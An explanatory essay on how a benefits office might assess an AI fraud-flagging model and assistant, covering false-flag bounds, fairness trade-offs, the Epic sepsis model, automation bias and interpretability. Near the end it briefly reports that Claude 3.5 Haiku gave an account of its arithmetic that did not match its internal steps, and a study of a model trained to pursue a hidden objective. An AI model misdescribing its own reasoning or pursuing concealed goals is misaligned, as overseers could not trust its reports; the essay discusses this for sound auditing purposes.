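The interval includes 2.7%, so the test doesn't show unequal treatment. If the model flagged this group at the same rate as everyone else, six or more flags in 100 would still occur about one time in twenty. An office that examined ten groups of this size would have roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one such result by luck.

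But the interval also includes 12%, more than four times the rate for everyone else, so the test doesn't show equal treatment either. If the group makes up 5% of honest applicants, or 1,960 people a year, the model could be falsely flagging between about 43 and 247 of them each year. The finding of "no significant difference" mostly reflects that the office tested too few people.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, points out that the rule of three applies to subgroups as well. Even with no flags among 100 people, the question would have remained open, because the upper bound on the subgroup's rate would have been about 3%, slightly above the rate for everyone else.

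The office can address this by testing more members of the group than a random sample would contain. If it tested 1,000 of them and the model flagged 60, the interval would shrink to about 4.6% to 7.7%, which would be good evidence of a higher rate. That sample would use about half of the group's honest applications in a year, so for still smaller groups the office may need to combine several years or accept that it can't know whether the rate is higher. If it can't know, the assessment should give the accepting official the interval instead of reporting that the model passed a fairness test.

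### When fairness measures conflict

More data won't resolve every disagreement about fairness. Suppose the office splits its applicants into two groups of equal size, and the true rate of serious false claims is three times as high in group B as in group A. The table compares two versions of the model. Each finds 60% of the false claims in each group and produces 1,120 false flags in total.

| | Group A | Group B |
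| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Serious false claims | 200 (1%) | 600 (3%) |
| False claims flagged, either version | 120 (60%) | 360 (60%) |
| **Version 1:** honest applications flagged | 566 (2.9%) | 554 (2.9%) |
| **Version 1:** share of flags that are correct | 17.5% | 39.4% |
| **Version 2:** honest applications flagged | 280 (1.4%) | 840 (4.3%) |
| **Version 2:** share of flags that are correct | 30% | 30% |

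In version 1, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag is much less likely to be correct for someone in group A than for someone in group B. In version 2, a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an honest person in group B is three times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group A.

No amount of engineering short of a perfect model can equalise everything. Let b be the share of applications in a group that are false, t the share of false claims the model finds, f the share of honest applications it flags, and v the share of its flags that are correct. By definition,

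v = tb ÷ [tb + f(1 − b)]

and rearranging gives

f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

A model may find the same share of false claims (t) in two groups, with the same share of its flags correct (v) in each. If the share of claims that are false (b) differs between the groups, then the share of true claims that the model wrongly flags (f) must differ too, unless the model finds no false claims or its flags are always correct.

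The office therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, and should do so before it sees the results. The case for equalising f is strong, because honest claimants are the ones harmed by a false flag, and how often flags on other people are right makes no difference to them. But v affects the caseworkers, who may start to trust flags on group B more and check them less.

The office should also be sceptical of b. Unless the data come from random investigations, a difference between groups may only reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate, as with the self-employed. It could then appear to justify version 2 even though the groups don't differ.

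### Testing without access to the model

An office without access to the code, model or data can query the system or have the vendor run test cases, as Vought suggests to federal agencies. He also requires the tests to reflect expected real-world outcomes, so the office should count wrongful suspensions as well as flags.

The office can learn a good deal by querying the system, without seeing the company's code. It can use its own confirmed files to estimate the false-flag rate, overall and for each group, with the same bounds as before. It can submit each file twice to see whether the output changes. It can also submit matched applications to see whether a detail such as the address affects the flag. The office should use fictitious claimants for any test in which the assistant could send an email or hold a payment.

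However, random queries often miss rare faults. Suppose the model misreads the age of anyone born on 29 February, about one person in 1,461. A random sample of 300 applicants has only a 19% chance of including one, whereas a programmer reading the code might spot the error in minutes. Testers without the code can partly make up for this by targeting unusual dates, missing fields and very large households. These tests can expose a fault but don't give an estimate of how often it occurs in use.

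It also helps to know how good the testers are at finding faults. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which here would be a version of the system with a known fault. Let a be the probability that the testers report a fault when there is one, and c the probability that they report one when there isn't. If they report nothing, the odds that the system has the fault change by a factor of

(1 − a) ÷ (1 − c)

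With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a clean report lowers the odds of a fault to a ninth of what they were. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.85, it lowers them only to two-thirds, because these testers also report faults in 85% of the systems that have none. A company that advertises only its 90% detection rate hasn't given the office enough information to interpret a clean report.

When the vendor runs the test, the office also has to trust that the vendor used the right system. The vendor might run a newer version or have staff correct the output before returning it. To check, the office can send the vendor 500 files without the investigators' findings, then put the same files through the live service a week later. Any differences between the two sets of results would need an explanation. The files must be new to the vendor, as in any test for leakage. If the vendor won't run them, the office still won't know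 the false-flag rate.

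## How the system will be used and who checks it

Even a well-measured false-flag rate describes only the office where it was measured, with its own applicants, staff and backlog. If two offices run the same model with the same error rates, but one restores a wrongly suspended payment in three days and the other takes six weeks, honest claimants at the second office face a much larger risk. The error rates can also change when a model moves to a new place. One of the best-documented cases is a hospital model that predicts sepsis.

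### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a severe, often fatal immune response to infection. Epic Systems, one of the largest American makers of health-record software, built a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. The company developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

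In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an *external validation* of a sepsis prediction tool, meaning they tested it on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. The test covered about 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that they left out scores produced after a clinician had intervened, when a warning would come too late to help.

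The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. They found an AUC of 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an alert was most likely to help.

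According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers hadn't calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two earlier studies. Epic also said they had set a low threshold for alerts, but that can't explain the 63%, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic and the researchers did define sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected.

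Later research supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model's AUC was 87% using predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 62% using only predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. In effect, the model's inputs had included clues to the answer, which is a form of leakage.

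The model's performance also varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

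In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, broadly in line with the 83% to 86% that Epic reported, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

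A hospital still couldn't have copied another's settings. A threshold of 14 out of 100 caught 60% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia caught the same share with a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. All four systems had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study doesn't show what happens if a hospital skips that step. Staff were already seeing the alerts, which may have influenced the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

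The benefits office can learn from this without spending much. It could run the model for three months and record its flags without showing them to caseworkers, while staff choose files in the old way. Investigators could then examine a sample of flagged and unflagged files, and the office could set its own threshold before a flag affected anyone.

### What to find out about use

A reviewer can learn most of what matters about use by watching people work and reading old case files.

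| Topic | What to find out | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected | How many have no savings, are disabled or struggle with official letters? | Trace how 20 households coped with a past suspension |
| Volume and speed | How many flags arrive on the busiest day, and how soon can a suspension follow? | Compare dates in the case system |
| Staff | Do caseworkers see a score, a reason or only the file, and for how long? | Sit beside them for a day |
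| Errors and outages | Who would notice a bad batch of flags, and what happens if the model is down? | Rehearse an outage |
| Appeals | How does a claimant learn the reason, and what do they live on meanwhile? | Follow old appeals from the first letter to the last payment |

A system's label is a poor substitute for these answers. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the type of human oversight to the level of risk, and give financial fraud detection as a case where monitoring and occasional intervention are enough. That much oversight might suit a bank that can unblock a card in minutes, but it wouldn't suit an office that takes six weeks to restore someone's rent money.

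Reviewing 1,600 flags a year takes about 107 hours at four minutes per file and 533 hours at 20 minutes. The extra 426 hours are roughly a quarter of one full-time caseworker's year. An office that considers this too expensive should say so in the assessment. The work can also be unevenly spread over the year. If 400 flags arrive in the fortnight after annual renewals, reviewing them at 20 minutes each would occupy nearly two caseworkers full-time.

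What staff see on the screen affects their decisions, though not always predictably. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) ran a field experiment in public employment agencies, giving caseworkers predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed. The predictions were meant to shift effort towards those at risk of long-term unemployment, but the caseworkers changed their behaviour in unintended ways.

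One option is to hide the model's score from caseworkers, as DWP does, so that they can't defer to it. The benefits office could do this by putting its 400 random checks of unflagged files into the same queue as the flagged files, without marking which are which. But most files in the queue would still be flagged ones, and caseworkers would soon guess this.

Reviewers tend to consider a model's wrong outputs but overlook cases where it gives no output. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no dependable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Depending on the site, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour. A nurse would be wrong to take the absence of an alert as reassurance about those patients. Benefits caseworkers could make the same mistake about paper applications if the model can't read them.

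### Over-reliance on AI advice

Organisations often describe a human check by stating who makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines one such description of Avola, a decision-support tool, in a public register of algorithms. The paper calls the promise of caseworker discretion a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because staff may believe that the tool simply applies the law and managers may encourage that belief.

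*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions this bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Experiments suggest the bias can be very large.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not the error rate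 of any real product.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. The AI advice in the study was real output, including mistakes, from GPT-4, which is now an old language model. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation agreed with it 25% to 31% of the time, while those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses agreed with the wrong top answer 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong answers 30% of the time and were the most accurate group overall, 12.2 percentage points above radiologists working without AI. The figures for wrong advice are uncertain because the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. But the experiment is still a good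 reason to test the actual screen that caseworkers will use.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, which is a reason to require that each statement in the assistant's summaries link to its source.

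Training may not solve it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations on six cases, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

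*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments to study discrimination. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both models equally often.

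Following the discriminatory model could make financial sense for participants, so they weren't necessarily being careless. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and that model was the more accurate of the two. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A caseworker whose manager counts suspensions would face a similar conflict, and reading more carefully wouldn't remove it.

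None of these percentages can stand in for q at the benefits office. The medical experiments tested doctors reading scans, not caseworkers reading payslips, and the advice the doctors received was wrong 20% to 50% of the time, whereas 70% of the model's flags are false. Caseworkers who see that many false flags might become more sceptical than the radiologists were, or they might stop reading the payslips. Walter (2023) argued that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case in question.

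### Seeded tests of the caseworkers' check

The office can measure q with a seeded test. It takes 60 old applications that the model flagged and a thorough investigation later cleared, changes the names and dates, and adds them to the ordinary queue over several weeks. Caseworkers know that the office runs such tests but not which files are test files. The payment system ignores any suspension on a test file.

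Caseworkers wrongly uphold 6 of the 60 false flags, or 10%. With a sample this small, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is about 19%. When the office repeats the test in a busy week, they wrongly uphold 15 of 60, or 25%, with an upper bound of about 36%. If caseworkers were equally accurate in both conditions, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in twenty, so the evidence that workload matters is decent but not overwhelming. The difference is large enough to act on, since at 1,120 false flags a year it would raise wrongful suspensions from 112 to 280.

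If six caseworkers handled ten test files each and one of them made five of the six errors, the office has a problem with that person's training or workload. The true q may also be higher than the test result, because the test can include only cases where somebody eventually found the truth, and it leaves out harder cases where the office never discovered its mistake.

The queue should also contain some proven false claims. If it contained only the 60 false flags, a caseworker could score perfectly by dismissing every flag without reading it.

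Routine statistics are easier to collect but provide weaker evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits, along with checks on how often officials override recommendations and whether they approve them faster than anyone could read them. A caseworker who never overrides a flag is plainly not checking, but a high override rate doesn't show that a caseworker is checking carefully. Suppose caseworkers uphold the flags on all 480 claims that really are false and 10% of the false flags, and so dismiss 63% of flags overall. Someone who dismissed 63% at random would have the same override rate but would wrongly uphold 37% of the false flags. Only a test with known answers would distinguish the two.

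Given the busy-week result, the office could cap each caseworker's daily files and keep paying claimants whose files are waiting. It should then repeat the test under the cap. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override. Caseworkers should get their own results, but probably not as a ranking, which could lead them to dismiss anything doubtful.

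### Appeals

An appeal can correct a mistake that the caseworker misses, provided the claimant knows there is something to challenge. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that people may not know that automated decision-making affects them. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British charity, who says people need this information to exercise their rights.

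The benefits office's suspension letter should state that a model selected the file, which fact the caseworker relied on, which document would settle the matter and whom to call. A claimant cannot respond to a vague phrase like "irregularities in your application." The reviewer could hand a draft letter to five people outside the office and ask each what they would do next.

Claimants' income during an appeal matters as much as whether they win. If payments continue until the decision, a wrongful suspension causes an honest claimant some worry and paperwork, but if payments stop, the claimant loses more with every week of delay. Continuing to pay also means paying some people who made false claims, so the office might prefer a hardship payment that covers rent and food.

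A low number of appeals isn't good evidence that the system works. If one in five wrongly suspended claimants appeals, ten successful appeals suggest about fifty wrongful suspensions. The office also shouldn't expect a right of appeal to make people accept the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which covers benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of AI in these decisions.

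### Consulting the people affected

Claimants know things that don't appear in the office's records, such as how soon a landlord acts on missed rent or whether the helpline answers before a prepaid phone runs out of credit. The office should ask them before it signs the contract, while it can still change the threshold, the letter or the suspension rule.

The office should recruit people whose payments it wrongly suspended, people who apply on paper, and members of small language communities, and it should pay them for their time. Claimants may not speak freely to the body that investigates them, so an advice charity could run the sessions and pass on comments without names. People can respond to a mock letter and a timeline of a suspension much more easily than to a description of a model. The assessment should then list each concern and what the office changed in response, or why it changed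 nothing.

Consultation has turned up facts that documents left out. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* reports that interviews with two former candidates helped show assessors of the municipal recruitment tool that people misunderstood who was evaluating them. In Britain, the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People suspected that the benefits department's algorithm unfairly targeted disabled claimants. The coalition investigated for three years with Foxglove, an organisation that challenges unfair algorithms. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that, as far as the investigators could tell, the algorithm did not influence the outcome of caseworkers' reviews. The department could have spared claimants that wait by publishing the answer at the start.

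Asking for views doesn't guarantee agreement. For Smart Check, a model for finding possible welfare fraud, Amsterdam consulted experts, ran bias tests and sought feedback from affected people. An article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website describes a pilot manager who "got a good feeling" from this work, and contrasts it with an opposing view of the same system. An office that consults should decide beforehand which objections would make it change or drop the project, because otherwise it can record every objection and still proceed as planned.

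### What gets lost between provider and deployer

Epic defended its sepsis model by attributing Michigan's poor results to a failure to calibrate the model locally. If that is right, hospitals couldn't rely on the advertised accuracy until they had done that work. The Pew Charitable Trusts notes that tailoring and validating such software requires significant investment and can take years. If the contract doesn't assign the work, the hospital and the provider can each assume that the other is responsible for it.

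The benefits office and its software company could easily do the same. The company may have assumed that caseworkers spend 20 minutes on each file and that a mistaken suspension lasts a week. In fact, the office allows four minutes per file and takes six weeks to correct a mistaken suspension, but nobody at the company has asked. The company knows that the model is unreliable for applicants with two part-time jobs, but the engineer who discovered this mentioned it only once, in a meeting with a procurement officer who has since left.

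A shared list of assumptions would catch much of this. The company writes down what its test results depend on, the office writes what it does in practice beside each item, and both sign. The reviewer looks for rows where the two entries don't match. The office should also commit in the list to reporting wrongful suspensions and successful appeals, because otherwise the company will probably hear about little except crashes.

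Published findings can fail to change practice. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released its replacement.

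## How well a reviewer must understand the system

A shared list of assumptions records how the office and the company expect people to use the model, but not why the model flags one application rather than another. The company's engineers may not know why either. Many models consist of thousands or billions of numbers learned from data, and nobody can find the reason for a result by reading them. Researchers call such a model a *black box*, and they disagree about whether a reviewer must understand its inner workings before an official signs.

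### Judging a model by its results

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if those models are less accurate and patients suffer as a result.

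London also pointed out that an experienced doctor's judgement is itself a black box, and harder to test than a model. The same is true of caseworkers who pick files by hunch.

But a drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas an accuracy test only measures whether a model's outputs match the recorded answers. For the benefits office, the equivalent of a drug trial would count wrongful suspensions, with real caseworkers doing the checking. The comparison with medicine is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence than a software company usually offers. A supplier can also update a model overnight, whereas a drug stays chemically the same after its trial.

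A model can also perform well in tests and still be dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger, and testing the model against the same records would not have revealed the problem. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

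A defender of London's view could reply that the prediction was right and that the mistake would be using it for a different decision, which is a fault in the choice of target rather than in the black box. That seems correct, but someone still has to notice the mismatch, and reading the model is one way to do so.

Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in medicine and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. On that view, the benefits office has less reason to worry about a model that only adds files to a list than about an assistant that can hold payments.

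### Choosing a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. According to the trade publication HealthExec, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues call a model *interpretable* if it uses a transparent function to make its predictions, and *explainable* if it remains a black box but has a second, simpler function that approximates it.

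One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than a hundred inputs. A model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. With the three-rule model, a defendant can check whether the court has the right age and record, but would struggle to find a typing error among a hundred secret inputs to COMPAS.

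Rudin objects to approximate explanations because they must sometimes be wrong: an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. Suppose the software company supplies a simple explanation that accounts for 90% of the benefits model's flags. For the other 160 flags a year, the caseworker would see an incorrect reason. The explanation's rate of agreement with the model across all applications would be as uninformative as overall accuracy, because an "explanation" under which the model never flags anyone would agree with it 96% of the time.

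Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and rent. The office can test this by asking for the best readable model the company can build. Suppose that model also flags 1,600 files but finds 456 false claims instead of 480, so it produces 1,144 false flags instead of 1,120. If caseworkers wrongly uphold 10% of the black box's false flags, it causes 112 wrongful suspensions a year. The readable model would cause fewer as long as caseworkers wrongly upheld less than

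112 ÷ 1,144 ≈ 9.8%

of its false flags. If seeing the rule behind a flag helped them cut the share to 8%, there would be about 92 wrongful suspensions. The office would still miss 24 more false claims, but a slightly less accurate model can clearly harm fewer honest people.

I think Rudin's advice is right for the flagging model, provided the loss of accuracy is this small. It doesn't help much with the proposed assistant, because nobody has a readable model that can summarise a folder of letters. A readable model can also be wrong. A simple points table trained on past recoveries would treat honest mistakes as false claims, just as a black box would. The calculation also depends on people catching more errors when they can see the reasons, and the experimental evidence for that is mixed.

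### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was right.

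Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps showing that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have been a warning. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

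Explanations can help in other settings. In the radiology experiment with advice from GPT-4, the doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a black-box system and the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. The effect seems to depend on the task and the format of the explanation, so the benefits office should run its seeded test with and without the explanation on screen.

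The office could probably detect the benefit of an explanation only if it were large. With about 100 false flags for each version of the screen, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrongly upheld flags from 25% to 10%. To have the same chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5%, it would need about 435 for each version, which is probably too many for an office with 1,600 real flags a year.

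### What interpretability methods can show a reviewer

For a model that scores applications, reviewers usually use a *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a score. It is most useful for deciding what to test. If the attributions suggest that calls to the helpline raise scores, the reviewer can change only that input in 500 old files and count how many flags change.

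Attributions can also mislead. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial records that two popular attribution methods generate, so the methods attributed its decisions to harmless inputs. A vendor would have to do this deliberately, but Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found a weakness that can arise without deception. The explanation methods they tested were poor at revealing that an image model relied on an irrelevant cue unless the tester already knew which cue to look for. Some also indicated cues that the model didn't use.

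Language models are harder to examine. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The benefits office therefore shouldn't treat the assistant's explanation of why it held a payment as a record of the cause. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

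In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Four teams are too few to show how often such audits work, but the office, like the fourth team, would only be able to query its model. Some outside evaluators of frontier developers get deeper access, but a benefits office that rents a model through a software company is unlikely to get it.

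### Conceptual soundness and effective challenge

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for longer than most organisations because they use models to price loans and estimate losses. The main American source is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It recommends a kind of understanding that falls between London's test results and Rudin's readable models.

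A model is *conceptually sound* if its design makes sense for its purpose and evidence supports the main choices behind it. The benefits office's reviewer would ask why the company chose each input, what it assumed and which alternatives it tried. The reviewer would also make small changes to the inputs. If raising the declared rent by 1% changes whether many files are flagged, the model is unstable and a claimant's treatment may depend on rounding.

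*Effective challenge* is critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Many reviewers lack influence. The internal reviewer under the US federal memorandum has incentives and perhaps competence, but can only comment. A good check, suggested in the 2011 guidance, is to look for actual cases where a review led to a change. A reviewer who has examined thirty systems without changing any of them probably has no influence.

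The two agencies also warned against relying on users to raise problems, because users are less likely to question results that favour them. The head of fraud investigations would probably notice if the model stopped finding false claims, but might not ask why suspensions had gone up.

In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The table compares the old and new versions.

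| | 2011 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change |
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence for the theory, data and assumptions | Kept, but interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than reviewing the theory |
| Use before validation is complete | Record the gap and add other controls | Still possible, for example in an urgent business need, with limits on use or closer monitoring |
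| Serious deficiencies | No use, or only under very tight constraints; rejection if the bank can't fix them | Corrective action may be warranted |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

The agencies kept both ideas in the new guidance, but it is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

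A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the benefits office were a bank, the guidance would cover its flagging model but not its assistant, although the assistant is harder to understand and can do more. The agencies say banks should use their ordinary risk management to choose controls for such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice published with the guidance, adds that the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI.

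In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks, and says that some principles from model risk management may still be instructive, with validation adapted to systems that change often or give varying answers.

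A benefits office could borrow the banks' method but would have to apply it to harm to people outside the office. The 2026 guidance for banks defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and its examples are losses and bad decisions at the bank. Under that definition, a claimant's missed rent would count only if it cost the institution money.

### Five questions for the reviewer

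These arguments suggest that a reviewer understands the system well enough if they can say where it will fail, how often, who would notice, what would stop the harm, and what finding would change the decision. Srivastava similarly asks where, when and for whom a claim about a system fails, and whether someone would detect the harm soon enough to act. The table gives possible answers for the benefits model.

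| Question | A useful answer | A useless answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where will it fail? | Applicants with two part-time jobs, and claimants whose letters wait in the mail room | All models make mistakes |
| How often? | 1,120 false flags a year, of which caseworkers wrongly upheld 10% in an ordinary test and 25% in a busy week | Rarely |
| Who would notice? | The appeals team, if the claimant appeals; otherwise an investigator who rechecks 30 suspensions a month | The caseworkers |
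| What would stop it? | The payment system blocks a suspension until the mail room has scanned every letter | Staff have had training |
| What would change the decision? | A seeded test in which caseworkers wrongly uphold more than 15% of false flags | Serious concerns |

The third question often gets the weakest answer. With 112 wrongful suspensions a year and one claimant in five appealing, the appeals team would see about two cases a month. If a fault doubled the wrongful suspensions, the team would see about four, and could easily put the increase down to chance for several months while honest people went without money.

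For the fourth question, Srivastava wants limits on a system's actions to be enforced by something that doesn't depend on the model's output. A block in the payment system meets this condition, but an instruction telling the assistant to be careful doesn't.

The accepting official should answer the fifth question before seeing the results. If no plausible finding would lead the official to refuse or restrict the system, the assessment can't affect the decision, no matter how well the reviewer understands the model.

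A reviewer can answer all five questions about the flagging model without seeing inside it, because false flags are common enough to count. A test of practical size can't rule out rare failures such as privacy leaks, so for those the reviewer needs some knowledge of how the system works, though this can be knowledge of the controls rather than the language model. For example, if the assistant can't open other claimants' files, the reviewer doesn't need to know how it chooses its words.

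### Measured uncertainty and unexamined questions

Even a good estimate of frequency is uncertain. The upper bound from the ordinary seeded test, about 19%, would mean about 213 wrongful suspensions a year instead of 112. The official can still decide whether 213 would be tolerable.

The problem with applicants who have two part-time jobs is different because nobody has counted them or tested the model on them, so there is no range to give the official. If the assessment form only allows a rating of low, medium or high, someone will probably write "medium" for both problems, and the form won't show the difference.

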